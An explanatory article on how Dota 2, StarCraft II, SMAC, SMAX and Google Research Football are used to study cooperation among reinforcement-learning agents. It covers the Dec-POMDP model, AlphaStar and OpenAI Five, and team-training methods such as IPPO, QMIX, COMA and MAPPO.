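# Dota 2, StarCraft and other team games as tests of cooperation among AI agents

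## Dota 2, StarCraft II and the problem of acting as a team

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are competitive video games that AI researchers use to study teamwork among machines. A side in either game has many things to do at once, sees only part of the map, and has fractions of a second for each decision. Researchers have trained software to play the full games and also small battles taken from them. Much of this research is about whether several decision-makers, each with its own view of events, can learn to act as a team. Such a decision-maker is called an *agent*, which means anything that receives observations and chooses actions. A person at a keyboard and a program that controls a single soldier are both agents.

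### The two games

In Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, two teams of five players compete on a square map. Each player controls one character, a *hero*, with its own abilities. The teams have bases in opposite corners, and a team wins by destroying the *ancient*, a large building inside the enemy base. Three paths connect the bases. Towers guard the paths, and a constant stream of *creeps*, weak computer-controlled soldiers, walks along them towards the enemy. Heroes earn gold, mostly by killing creeps and enemy heroes and by destroying buildings, and spend it on items that make them stronger. Only the hero that lands the killing blow on a creep gets its gold, and teammates cannot give each other gold, so a team has to decide which heroes get the gold from creeps.

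*Fog of war* hides every part of the map that is not close to a team's own units or buildings. All five heroes on a team share the same view. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that a game runs at 30 frames per second for about 45 minutes, or roughly 80,000 frames.

StarCraft II, from Blizzard Entertainment, is a war game that people mostly play one against one. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, describe how a player gathers two resources, constructs buildings that produce soldiers and machines, assembles an army, and wins by eliminating all of the opponent's buildings. A game takes from a few minutes to an hour. StarCraft II also has fog of war, so players must send units to see what the opponent is doing. Each player picks one of three races with different units. Those that appear often in experiments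 include Marines (Terran), Stalkers and Zealots (Protoss), and Zerglings (Zerg).

Players call running the economy and the overall strategy *macromanagement*, and controlling single units in a fight *micromanagement*. In micromanagement, *focus fire* means that several units shoot the same enemy until it dies and then move to the next. *Overkill* is damage beyond what was needed to kill. *Kiting* is luring an enemy into a chase while staying far enough away to take little damage.

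Five people play one side of Dota 2, but a single StarCraft player commands hundreds of units and has nobody to coordinate with. To study teamwork in StarCraft, researchers assign each unit to a separate agent. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) did this for a set of small battles.

### Learning to play, and playing together

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. In modern work the rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which outputs a probability for each possible action. If a hero has low health and two enemies are nearby, a Dota policy might assign a 90% probability to retreating and 10% to attacking.

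*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. A Marine that starts out moving and shooting at random will sometimes damage an enemy. If damage earns reward, training makes the actions that caused the damage more likely, and after enough battles the Marine no longer shoots at random.

In *self-play*, an agent or team trains against copies or past versions of itself. One Dota policy can control all ten heroes in a game, so the opposing team improves as fast as the learner. But Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that a self-play learner may cycle among strategies, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, without improving overall.

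Coordination, cooperation and communication are also easy to confuse. *Coordination* is choosing actions that fit together, as when two heroes attack the same enemy at the same moment. Agents may need to coordinate even when they want exactly the same thing. *Cooperation* is acting for joint benefit, including when interests partly conflict. A Dota player who cares about personal statistics but leaves the gold to a teammate is cooperating. *Communication* is passing information from one agent to another. A player can warn the team over voice chat that an enemy has disappeared from view, but a hero that suddenly turns back can also convey this to a teammate who has learned what the turn means.

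Agents can sometimes coordinate without sending each other messages. OpenAI (2018) reported that an early version of its Dota system, OpenAI Five, had begun to beat amateur teams without an explicit communication channel between the heroes' networks. The heroes' shared view through the fog presumably helped, since they had less to tell each other.

### Two units, two enemies

Agents with the same goal still face the problem of acting as a team, and even a very small battle shows why.

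Two friendly units face two enemies, Left and Right, each with 10 health. A shot does 5 damage. In each round the friendly units fire at the same time, and then every surviving enemy fires once and hits. Both friendly units see the whole scene and want the team to take as few hits as possible.

If both units shoot Left, it dies at once. Right fires once and dies in the next round, so the team takes one hit. If the units split their fire, both enemies survive the first round with 5 health and shoot back. Each unit then finishes its own target, and the team has taken two hits.

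| | Unit 2 shoots Left | Unit 2 shoots Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1 shoots Left** | 1 hit | 2 hits |
| **Unit 1 shoots Right** | 2 hits | 1 hit |

Suppose each unit picks its first target by tossing a coin. They match with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, so the expected number of hits is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5. Neither unit can lower this number alone, because always shooting Left or always shooting Right still matches a coin-tossing partner only half the time. The number falls only if the two choices are linked.

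The units could coordinate their fire through a convention such as "Left first", a message, or a short delay that lets one unit see where the other is aiming. "Right first" would work just as well as "Left first". But if one unit follows "Left first" and the other follows "Right first", they split their fire every time and take two hits, which is worse than choosing targets by coin toss.

The units should sometimes shoot different targets, as they should after a split first round, when each enemy has 5 health left. If both units then shoot Left, one shot is wasted and Right survives to land a third hit. Which actions work together depends on the situation, so agents need to read the situation in the same way to coordinate well.

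### The standard model of a team

Coordination becomes much harder when the agents see different things. If a hill blocks unit 1's view so that it sees only Right, the "Left first" convention fails. Unit 2 cannot tell that the convention has failed unless it can work out what unit 1 sees.

The standard model for such problems is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. It is a list of ingredients, which Samvelyan and colleagues write as ⟨S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ⟩. Take a SMAC battle of five allied Marines against six enemy Marines:

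- **n** is the number of agents, here five. The enemy Marines do not count as agents, because a script inside the game moves them and they belong to the environment.
- **S** is the set of states. One state is the full truth about the battle at one instant, including the position and health of every unit on the map.
- **U** is the set of actions open to each agent: move in some direction, attack a particular enemy within range, stop, or do nothing. The five simultaneous choices make up a *joint action* **u**.
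- **P**(s′ | s, **u**) is the probability that state s′ follows when the team takes joint action **u** in state s.
- **r**(s, **u**) is the reward, a single number that every member of the team receives equally. This is a *shared reward*. By default SMAC gives points for damage and kills, with a bonus for winning.
- **Z** is the set of possible observations, and **O** determines which one each agent gets. A Marine observes the distance, relative position, health and type of units inside a circle around it. It cannot tell a teammate outside the circle from a dead one.
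- **γ** (gamma), at least 0 and below 1, discounts later rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ as much as one that arrives now, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37%.

The problem is "decentralised" because each agent's policy can use only the history of that agent's own observations and actions. It is "partially observable" because an observation doesn't fully reveal the true state, and "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. The aim is to find five policies that together maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards.

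A Dec-POMDP with a single agent is a POMDP, and if that agent also sees the true state, it is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) worked out how much harder the team version is. They considered problems with a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states, and asked whether some joint policy reaches a given expected total reward. For an MDP, this question can be answered in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a POMDP, it is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents, it is complete for NEXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time by a machine that can guess the answer and then only has to write it down and check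 it. NEXP-complete problems provably cannot be solved in polynomial time. If NEXP differs from EXP, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in exponential time, as most theorists believe, then even exponential time is not enough in the worst case.

Even a small team problem can have a huge number of possible policies. Suppose two agents each have two possible observations and two actions, and they act five times. Each agent has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible observation histories, and a deterministic policy must specify an action for each. That makes 2³¹, or about two billion, policies per agent and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies. A single agent acting alone also has many possible policies, but it can summarize its history as a probability for each state of the world and plan from there. An agent in a team must also consider what the others have observed, because their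 actions will depend on it.

In their proof, Bernstein and colleagues started from a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. Given some types of square tile and rules about which may lie next to which, the problem is to decide whether the tiles can cover an enormous board. They turned this into a game for two agents, in which each agent learns the location of only its own square and names a tile for it. The team loses reward if the two answers could not belong to the same legal tiling. The agents can avoid this loss for every pair of squares only if their policies encode the same complete, legal tiling from the start, so finding the best joint policy amounts to solving the puzzle. As in the "Left first" example, the agents need a convention, but this one must cover an exponentially large number of cases.

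The theorem is about exact solutions in the worst case, and a particular battle with five Marines may be far easier. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) argue in *SMACv2* that the difficulty depends on whether one agent sees something that bears on another agent's choice and that the other can neither see nor infer. A battle can satisfy the formal definition of a Dec-POMDP and contain very little hidden information of this kind. In practice, researchers do not try to compute the best joint policy. They train policies that are good enough to win, and they generally have no exact optimum to compare them with.

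### Why researchers chose these games

Chess and Go had been useful for AI research, but in both games the players can see the whole board and have plenty of time to think. The table compares them with the newer games. The StarCraft figures come from the 2019 paper on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the full game, and the rest come from Berner and colleagues.

| Game | Typical length | Options at each decision | Hidden information |
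|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 80 moves | about 35 | none |
| Go | 150 moves | about 250 | none |
| Dota 2 | about 20,000 steps, at one step every fourth frame | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero | fog of war |
| StarCraft II | thousands of actions | about 10²⁶ | fog of war |

The option counts call for some caution because they depend on how researchers connect the program to the game. The 2017 StarCraft paper gave a count of about 10⁸ for its point-and-click interface, eighteen orders of magnitude below the AlphaStar figure for the same game. The game lengths are more reliable. Long games also create another difficulty, because a player decides early which units to build and may not find out whether that was wise until the armies meet thousands of steps later.

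These games also had practical advantages. Vinyals and colleagues observe in the 2017 paper that a game has a clear measure of success, that it runs the same way in every laboratory, and that its designers made it hard for people, so a researcher cannot tune the challenge to suit an algorithm. Software can also repeat a game at a rate no robot could match. In 2018 OpenAI's system played 180 years' worth of Dota against itself every day, using 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores. Skilled opponents were easy to find. Dota 2 averaged between 500,000 and a million simultaneous players from 2013 to 2019, and full-time professionals competed for a championship prize pool of more than $35 million in 2019. StarCraft programs also had plenty of room to improve, since amateurs could still beat the best of them in 2017.

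Long games, fog of war and a huge choice of actions would be just as hard for a single player, so none of these difficulties is specific to teamwork.

### What the wider field wants to learn

Among these works, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest statement of aims for teamwork. It defines problems of cooperation as situations where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so, and it calls for AI research that helps machines and people solve them. It arranges games on a line from pure common interest, where whatever is better for one player is better for the others, to pure conflict, where one player's gain is always another's loss. Between these ends is a broad range of mixed-motive games, in which players' interests partly agree and partly clash.

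Two-player StarCraft is a game of pure conflict, with no room for cooperation. Dota 2 is a contest between two teams, but Dafoe and colleagues note that the members of each team have purely common interests. They thought AI researchers had put too much of their effort into conflict games. In a rough keyword count, 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflict games, compared with 2% in economics.

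"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" names four capabilities that cooperation draws on. The first is understanding, which includes predicting what others will do. The second is communication, which requires that sender and receiver attach the same meaning to a signal, and which suffers when the channel is narrow or slow. The third is commitment, which means making promises that others can rely on. The fourth is institutions, which are shared rules ranging from laws to simple conventions such as which side of the road to drive on.

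Knowing what everyone wants is not always enough, as Dafoe and colleagues illustrate with the Stag Hunt. Two hunters each get 1 if both go after the stag. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets −1.2, and one who settles for a hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Both know that they both prefer the joint stag hunt. Still, going for the stag is better on average only if the partner will do the same with probability above 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. Unlike the two shooters, who had no way to pick between two equally good plans, the hunters can see which plan is best, but each needs enough confidence in the other to follow it. A believable announcement of "stag" would solve the problem, because a hunter who expects to be believed does best by going through with it.

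How well an agent cooperates also depends on its partners. Dafoe and colleagues want to study cooperation among machines, between machines and people, and in larger mixed groups. They mention self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers who inch forward at junctions. They also acknowledge that a group that cooperates well can use this skill to exclude or coerce outsiders. Dota is a mild example of cooperation used against others, since five heroes coordinate to defeat five opponents.

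A team game with a shared reward can test understanding, communication and conventions, but it hardly tests commitment, because a player who receives the team's reward has nothing to gain by breaking a promise to the team. For the capabilities such a game can test, Dafoe and colleagues want environments where cooperative skills are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". A win over strong opponents is good evidence that a team learned something difficult, but much weaker evidence that cooperative skill was crucial, since five heroes with superb individual aim and timing might beat a better-coordinated team.

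## Deciding who is an agent, what it sees and how fast it must act

A researcher who connects software to a game must decide who controls the units, what each controller can see, how quickly it may respond and how much computing each experiment will take. A StarCraft II battle with 27 soldiers can test how well one agent commands them all or how well 27 agents, each controlling one soldier, coordinate, so a win means something different in each case.

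### One commander or many agents

AlphaStar plays the full game of StarCraft II as a single agent. One neural network receives a list of the visible units and chooses an action, the units that will carry it out, a target and when to observe the game next. It can send twenty Stalkers to attack a building with a single order, and the Stalkers make no decisions of their own that would need coordinating.

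"Multi-agent" in the title of the AlphaStar paper refers to the opponents AlphaStar trained against. Vinyals and colleagues first trained a network for each of the three races to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. On average, these networks already ranked above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then improved them through games against a *league*, a growing collection of saved networks.

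Researchers train agents in a league because a network with only one opponent may learn only how to beat that opponent. Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues found a clear case in their simulator of eleven-a-side football, described in *Google Research Football* (2019). They trained policy A against the simulator's built-in bot, and A won by 4.25 goals on average. They then trained policy B against a frozen copy of A. B beat A by 11.93 goals on average but lost to the bot by 0.27.

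Twelve networks trained in the AlphaStar league at the same time. Three *main agents*, one per race, would later play against people. They played 35% of their games against each other's latest versions and most of the rest against saved players. If a main agent beat a saved player with probability x, it chose that player with a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ. With p = 2, a player it beat 40% of the time got a weight of 0.36 and one it beat 90% of the time got 0.01, so it met the harder opponent 36 times as often. Three *main exploiters* played only against the main agents to find their weaknesses. Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 1,540 to 1,824.

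After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players. The three main agents then played people anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's matchmaking service. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all at Grandmaster level and above 99.8% of ranked players. Because the agents were anonymous, these games do not measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly. The games are strong evidence of skill at StarCraft, but they do not test teamwork, because each side had only one decision-maker.

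SMAC makes each unit in the army a separate agent. Samvelyan and colleagues designed 14 battles against a scripted enemy set to "very difficult". In some the armies are equal, in others the enemy has more units, and a few require a particular trick. In the battle called corridor, for instance, six Zealots have to block a narrow passage against 24 Zerglings. StarCraft units normally return fire without waiting for an order, but SMAC turns this off for the allied units, so the agents must choose every attack.

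In Google Research Football, the settings determine which players the policy controls. By default it moves only one active player, usually the one near the ball, and a scripted bot moves the teammates. An early version had an action for switching the active player in defence, but policies learned to use it to hand control back to the bot, so Kurach and colleagues removed it. They also tried giving one policy control of one, two or three attackers in a drill against a defender and a goalkeeper. After 50 million steps, the scores were 0.68, 0.81 and 0.86 goals per attempt, respectively. The higher scores show the benefit of controlling more players, but a single policy moved them all, so the experiment didn't test whether separately controlled players could learn to coordinate.

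*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that researchers can control a football team with one agent or use a separate agent for each player. Two papers can both report results on Google Research Football but test quite different things. According to *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023), the lack of standard settings for the multi-agent version has made studies hard to compare.

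For any system of this kind, it helps to ask whether the agents have separate inputs, make separate decisions and receive separate rewards.

The units in AlphaStar's army do not have separate inputs, decisions or rewards. SMAC's units have separate inputs and make separate decisions, but they share one reward. OpenAI Five's heroes make separate decisions from nearly identical inputs, and their rewards are partly individual. Within each team, SMAC's standard agents and OpenAI Five's heroes run copies of one network, which is called *parameter sharing*. They still decide separately, since each copy has its own memory and chooses only its own unit's action.

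As in the battle against Left and Right, separate decisions are enough to create a coordination problem. The problem is harder when agents also receive separate inputs, and separate rewards can give an agent a reason not to help its teammates.

### What each agent sees

A SMAC unit sees only what lies within a distance of 9. It observes the position, health and type of each unit in this range, as well as its *shields*, an extra layer of protection that Protoss units have. It also observes the last action of every teammate in view and the terrain at eight points around it. The full state of the battle is available only during training.

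The shooting range is 6, so a unit usually has to walk towards an enemy it can already see before it can fire. A *mask* shows each agent which actions are currently possible, so it doesn't have to discover by trial and error which orders have no effect. A Marine facing six enemies has 12 actions: four directions of movement, stop, do nothing, and one attack for each enemy. If only enemies 2 and 5 are within range, the mask rules out the other four attacks. The number of actions varies from 7 in a battle with one enemy to 70 with 64. Google Research Football has no such mask, as *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) points out, so a player has to learn that it cannot shoot without the ball.

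An agent with a limited view has reason to infer what it cannot see. Suppose a Marine sees a teammate 8 to the east whose last action was an attack on enemy 4, which the Marine cannot see. The teammate can only hit enemies within 6, so enemy 4 must be roughly to the east and between 9 and 14 away. If the teammate then walks out of view, the Marine will have to remember this, because its next observation will not include it.

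An agent needs a *recurrent* network to remember, because such a network carries a summary of past observations from one step to the next. Samvelyan and colleagues compared agents with and without one. Memory was crucial when three Stalkers faced five Zealots, a battle the Stalkers can win only by kiting the Zealots around the map for at least 100 steps. The agents did not need memory when three Stalkers and five Zealots fought an identical army.

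Hidden information matters little when everything relevant is within view. Once two small armies have met, all the units may be within the sight range of 9, so five agents see the same scene from slightly different positions. Hidden information also matters little if an enemy always starts in the same spot and behaves in the same way, because agents can learn in training where it will be. This predictability turned out to be a serious problem in SMAC.

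Agents in Kurach and colleagues' football simulator see the full state of the game, which includes the coordinates of the ball and every player on both teams, along with tiredness, yellow cards and the score. Researchers can supply this state as a screen image, as a list of 115 numbers, or as a "mini map" of four grids that mark the home team, the away team, the ball and the active player. If separate agents control two attackers, neither has to guess what the other has seen, but they must still settle which one passes and which one runs into space, much like the two units choosing between Left and Right.

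Even an agent with a full view of the game may need memory, because a single mini map shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Giving the policy several consecutive maps raised its average winning margin against the easy bot from 9.75 to 12.89 goals after 500 million steps, although the results with single maps varied a lot from run to run.

### How fast an agent may act

Speed can partly replace coordination. If a hero can respond to a teammate's attack almost instantly, the two have less need to agree on it beforehand. Speed also affects comparisons with people, who take time to notice things and are limited in how fast they can click.

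OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, so each hero can take 7.5 actions per second. A surprising event may fall on any of the four frames that the program receives together, and the game runs for another four while the network calculates. The response therefore comes 5 to 8 frames after the event, which is 167 to 267 milliseconds, or 217 on average. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for people in controlled experiments, and think people are probably slower in a real Dota game.

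The program also has no limit on its attention. At every step, each hero's network receives about 16,000 values describing everything the team can see, while a person has to click around the map to find the same information. Berner and colleagues did not believe this difference significantly biased the comparison with people.

Vinyals and colleagues put more restrictions on AlphaStar. It has a *camera*, a window that covers part of the map, and moving the window uses actions. Outside the window, it gets less information about enemy units and cannot do certain things, such as place buildings. It can take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. In live games, each action comes about 110 milliseconds after the observation that led to it. AlphaStar also decides in advance when to look again, on average after 370 milliseconds but sometimes after several seconds, so it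 can be late to notice an ambush.

In December 2018, before these limits were in place, an earlier version beat two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, five games to none each. That version did not have to move a camera to see the map, its limit on actions was looser, and Wünsch was not playing his usual race. A prototype that had to use a camera later lost a game to Komincz.

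People disagreed about whether such matches were fair. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on matches between programs and people, cites an article whose headline said that OpenAI was winning at Dota 2 because it was "basically cheating". *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) reports the argument that fairness in every respect was impossible at the time, partly because programs and people use such different interfaces. But DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the Grandmaster result, called the conditions "professionally approved". The approval came from Wünsch, a professional player who said that playing the restricted version "feels very fair". He had also advised the team and was an author of the paper, so his verdict was not independent.

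Vinyals and colleagues found that lowering the cap on AlphaStar's actions made it much weaker, but raising the cap did not make it stronger. They suggest that with more actions it refined small manoeuvres instead of learning new strategies. Having to use the camera also weakened it. Before any reinforcement learning, the network beat the game's "Elite" bot in 96% of games without the camera and 87% with it. This gives some reason to think that OpenAI Five's unrestricted view may have made a significant difference.

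Even when a program's reaction time matches that of professional players, other factors affect how often it beats them. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a program for one-on-one fights that acted with an average delay of 230 milliseconds, the average reaction time of professionals in that game. Three versions with this same delay played against professionals. The aggressive version won 11 of 12 games, the balanced version 5 of 12 and the defensive version 5 of 10.

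My reading of the dispute has no bearing on most research on teamwork, which compares one learning method with another. The methods all use the same interface, so it doesn't matter whether a person would find it fair. There is usually no time limit on choosing an action, either. SMAC and Google Research Football wait for the agents' actions before the game moves on. A step in SMAC covers eight ticks, or about a third of a second of game time, however long the network takes to choose. A language model that needs several seconds to answer can therefore play in these environments, but it would be too slow for a live match.

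### What a faster simulator gains and drops

SMAC runs the real StarCraft II program, which is slow and takes up a lot of memory. One training run lasts 8 to 16 hours on a single graphics processor, and Samvelyan and colleagues recommend five runs for each result. Testing one method on all 14 battles therefore takes 560 to 1,120 hours, or between three and seven weeks. This encourages researchers to test less. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 75 papers on multi-agent learning, half of which used only one environment and another 30% two.

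JaxMARL is a library of environments and learning methods that run entirely on a graphics processor. It can simulate thousands of games in parallel, and it loses no time copying data between the game and the network. Its substitute for SMAC is called SMAX. In a battle of five units against five, with random actions, SMAC runs at 83 steps per second. One copy of SMAX runs at 540, and 10,000 copies together reach 2.7 million. The gain in a single training run is smaller, at up to 31 times, because the network needs computing time too. The speed-up reaches 40,000 times only when many runs share one processor. Rutherford and colleagues compared two families of learning methods, and an average run with the faster family took ten minutes.

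SMAX gets this speed by leaving out the StarCraft II engine. Units are discs on a flat plane. Protoss units have extra health instead of shields, and Zerg units do not heal. These changes probably matter little in a short fight. SMAX also lacks the Colossus, the Baneling and the Medivac (which heals teammates), and their absence matters more. The published list of SMAX scenarios includes only eight of SMAC's 14 battles. Four of the six missing battles need one of these units, and a fifth, corridor, is entirely about using the terrain.

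SMAC and SMAX also differ in their opponents. SMAC's enemies walk to a fixed point, attack whatever they meet, and often fail to chase units that run away. SMAX's enemies search for targets, each using only what it can see. Rutherford and colleagues argue that a team could always win half its battles by copying this script, so any lower win rate is a failure to learn. That holds when the armies are equal, but five Marines copying the script would probably lose to six.

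SMAX changes SMAC's rewards, arguably for the better. In SMAC's battle of 27 Marines against 30, agents that act at random collect about 10 of the 20 available points, nearly all of them for damage and kills. In SMAX, damage always accounts for half of the total reward and winning for the other half. SMAX also lets learned teams fight each other, which would take considerable engineering work in SMAC.

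Because SMAX and SMAC differ in so many ways, their win rates are not comparable, even for battles with the same name. SMAX is useful for comparing methods over many runs, and researchers still use it this way. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, for example, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) used SMAX and two other sets of tasks to test a new way for teams to explore.

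### The environments side by side

| Environment | Agents on the learning side | View | Reward | Length of an episode | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, as AlphaStar played it | 1 | what the army can see, with full detail only inside the camera | winning or losing, plus training rewards for following human strategies | about 10 minutes, thousands of actions | 44 days for 12 networks, each on 32 of Google's AI chips |
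| Dota 2, as OpenAI Five played it | 5 | nearly the same for all five heroes, limited by fog of war | winning, plus gold, kills, buildings and other events | about 45 minutes, 20,000 steps | 10 months, using thousands of graphics processors |
| SMAC | 2 to 27 | within 9 of each unit | shared: damage, kills and winning | one battle, with a time limit | 8 to 16 hours per run on one graphics processor |
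| Google Research Football | 1, or one per player | all players and the ball | +1 or −1 per goal, with optional rewards for advancing the ball | 3,000 steps for a match, up to 400 for most drills | 140 million steps per day on one six-core machine, before the cost of learning |
| SMAX | 3 to 27 | within each unit type's own sight range | shared: half for damage, half for winning | one battle | about 10 minutes per run with the faster methods |

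## Training a team on a shared reward and comparing the methods

The main methods for training a team of agents differ in how they handle two difficulties that a single learner does not have. The team's shared reward does not show which agents earned it, and each agent's team-mates change their behaviour as they learn.

### Credit and changing team-mates

Suppose two Marines face one enemy. Marine 1 shoots and kills it while Marine 2 walks into a wall, and each receives the team's 10 points. Training then makes Marine 2 slightly more inclined to walk into walls. This error averages out slowly over many battles. In a team of 27, each agent's own contribution is hard to detect among the effects of the 26 others. *Credit assignment* means working out which agent's action caused a reward and when that action occurred. OpenAI made this easier for OpenAI Five by mixing individual rewards with the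 team's.

In the battle against Left and Right, a change in one unit's behaviour can make what its team-mate has learned wrong. If unit 2 starts out shooting Left 80% of the time, unit 1 can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 hits from the enemy if it shoots Left and 1.8 if it shoots Right, so it learns to shoot Left. But if unit 2 has meanwhile drifted to shooting Left only 30% of the time, the figures become 1.7 and 1.3, and shooting Left is now the worse choice. Researchers call an environment that shifts like this *non-stationary*. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues note that a learner in such an environment loses the usual guarantee of convergence. It also cannot always tell chance events in the game from a partner's experiments. In their 2026 work on exploration, Son and colleagues describe how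 one agent can try something new and lower the reward, which its partners mistake for a failure, so they abandon what had been working.

Many methods deal with these difficulties by using more information in training than the agents will have when they play. In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the learning algorithm may use the full state and every agent's observations, but each finished policy uses only its own agent's observations.

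### Learning independently

The simplest approach is to train each agent separately, treating its team-mates as part of the environment. In *independent Q-learning*, agent a learns a function Q_a(τ, u), which estimates the discounted future reward if the agent takes action u after the history τ and then acts as well as it can. After each step, training moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q_a(τ′, u′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If r = 2, γ = 0.99 and the best next action has an estimated value of 10, the target is 11.9. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value.

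*Independent PPO*, or IPPO, applies a popular single-agent method, proximal policy optimisation, to each agent separately. The agent has a policy π and a *critic* V, a second network that predicts future reward from the agent's own observation z. The prediction error at step t is

δ_t = r_t + γV(z_{t+1}) − V(z_t),

and a weighted sum of the errors from step t onwards gives the *advantage* A_t, which is positive if things went better than the critic predicted. With ρ as the new probability of the chosen action divided by the old one, training maximises

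min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A).

The clip function cuts ρ off at the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2, and an action has an initial probability of 0.25 and an advantage of 2. Raising the probability to 0.30 raises the objective to 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. Raising it further does not increase the objective, which removes the incentive to change the policy by more than about 20% in one update.

Keeping updates small matters more in a team, because each agent's policy is part of its team-mates' environment. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the clipping that kept updates small, their agents did poorly in all six SMAC battles tested. Lowering the learning rate instead did not restore performance, so the benefit of clipping did not come simply from slower learning.

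### Splitting up the team's value

At the other extreme, one network could learn the value of every joint action. Five Marines with 12 actions each have 12⁵ = 248,832 joint actions, and a single Marine could not use a table of their values to choose its action from its own observations alone. *Value decomposition* avoids both problems by building the team's value out of individual values. It relies on a condition that Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call individual-global-max. Under this condition, if every agent picks the action with the highest individual value, the result is the joint action with the highest team value.

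*Value decomposition networks* (VDN) satisfy this condition with a plain sum:

Q_tot(τ, **u**) = Q_1(τ_1, u_1) + … + Q_n(τ_n, u_n).

Training compares Q_tot with the team's reward and adjusts all the individual values together. If kills follow when Marine 1 shoots, regardless of what Marine 2 does, training raises Marine 1's value for shooting but not Marine 2's value for walking into walls. VDN learns to assign credit this way without a hand-written rule.

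However, a sum cannot represent overkill. Suppose an enemy has 5 health, one shot does 5 damage, and the kill is worth 1 point. The team gets 1 point if one or both of its two units shoot, and 0 if neither does. In a sum, the second unit's shot would have to add as much as the first, so the total when both shoot would be 2 instead of 1.

QMIX allows more than a sum. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a *mixing network* that combines the individual values under one restriction:

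∂Q_tot / ∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a.

The team value never falls when one agent's value rises, so each agent can still choose its own highest-valued action without consulting the others. Q_tot can now represent the overkill case exactly if shooting has a value of 1, holding fire has a value of 0, and Q_tot is the smaller of 1 and Q_1 + Q_2.

QMIX enforces the restriction by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network. Separate networks, called *hypernetworks*, generate these weights from the full state of the battle. *QMIX* (2018), which introduced the method, explains that feeding the state directly into the mixing network would be too restrictive, because the team's value may rise or fall as a feature of the state increases, and non-negative weights would only let it rise. The hypernetworks and the mixing network are needed only in training. The loss is (Q_tot − y)², where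 the target y = r + γ max Q_tot(s′, **u′**) is computed with an older copy of the weights to keep it steady.

VDN and QMIX are *off-policy* methods, which store past battles and learn from them repeatedly. IPPO is *on-policy*, which means it learns from battles the current policy has just played and then discards them, so it usually needs more battles.

### Central critics

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, attacks credit assignment directly. A central critic learns Q(s, **u**), the value of a joint action in the full state, and COMA compares an agent's action with the other things that agent might have done:

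A_a = Q(s, **u**) − Σ π_a(u′ | τ_a) Q(s, (**u**₋ₐ, u′)).

The sum runs over agent a's possible actions u′, while **u**₋ₐ, the actions of its team-mates, stays fixed. Suppose that in the battle against Left and Right, both units shot Left, for a value of −1 (one hit). If unit 1 had been equally likely to shoot Right, for a value of −2, the sum is −1.5 and unit 1's advantage is −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5. For the Marine that walked into a wall while its team-mate made the kill, every alternative has the same value, so its advantage is zero and the kill does not reinforce walking into the wall.

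COMA's drawback is its fully centralised critic, which Rashid and colleagues consider impractical with more than a handful of agents. COMA is also on-policy. In their SMAC experiments, QMIX learned faster than COMA and reached better final performance.

MAPPO, or multi-agent PPO, makes a smaller change to IPPO, giving the critic the full state during training and leaving the policies unchanged. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found that performance depended on the critic's exact input. Joining all the agents' observations into one long list worked badly, especially with many agents. SMAC's summary of the state worked better, but it omits details such as which attacks an agent can currently make. The best input combined that summary with the agent's own observation.

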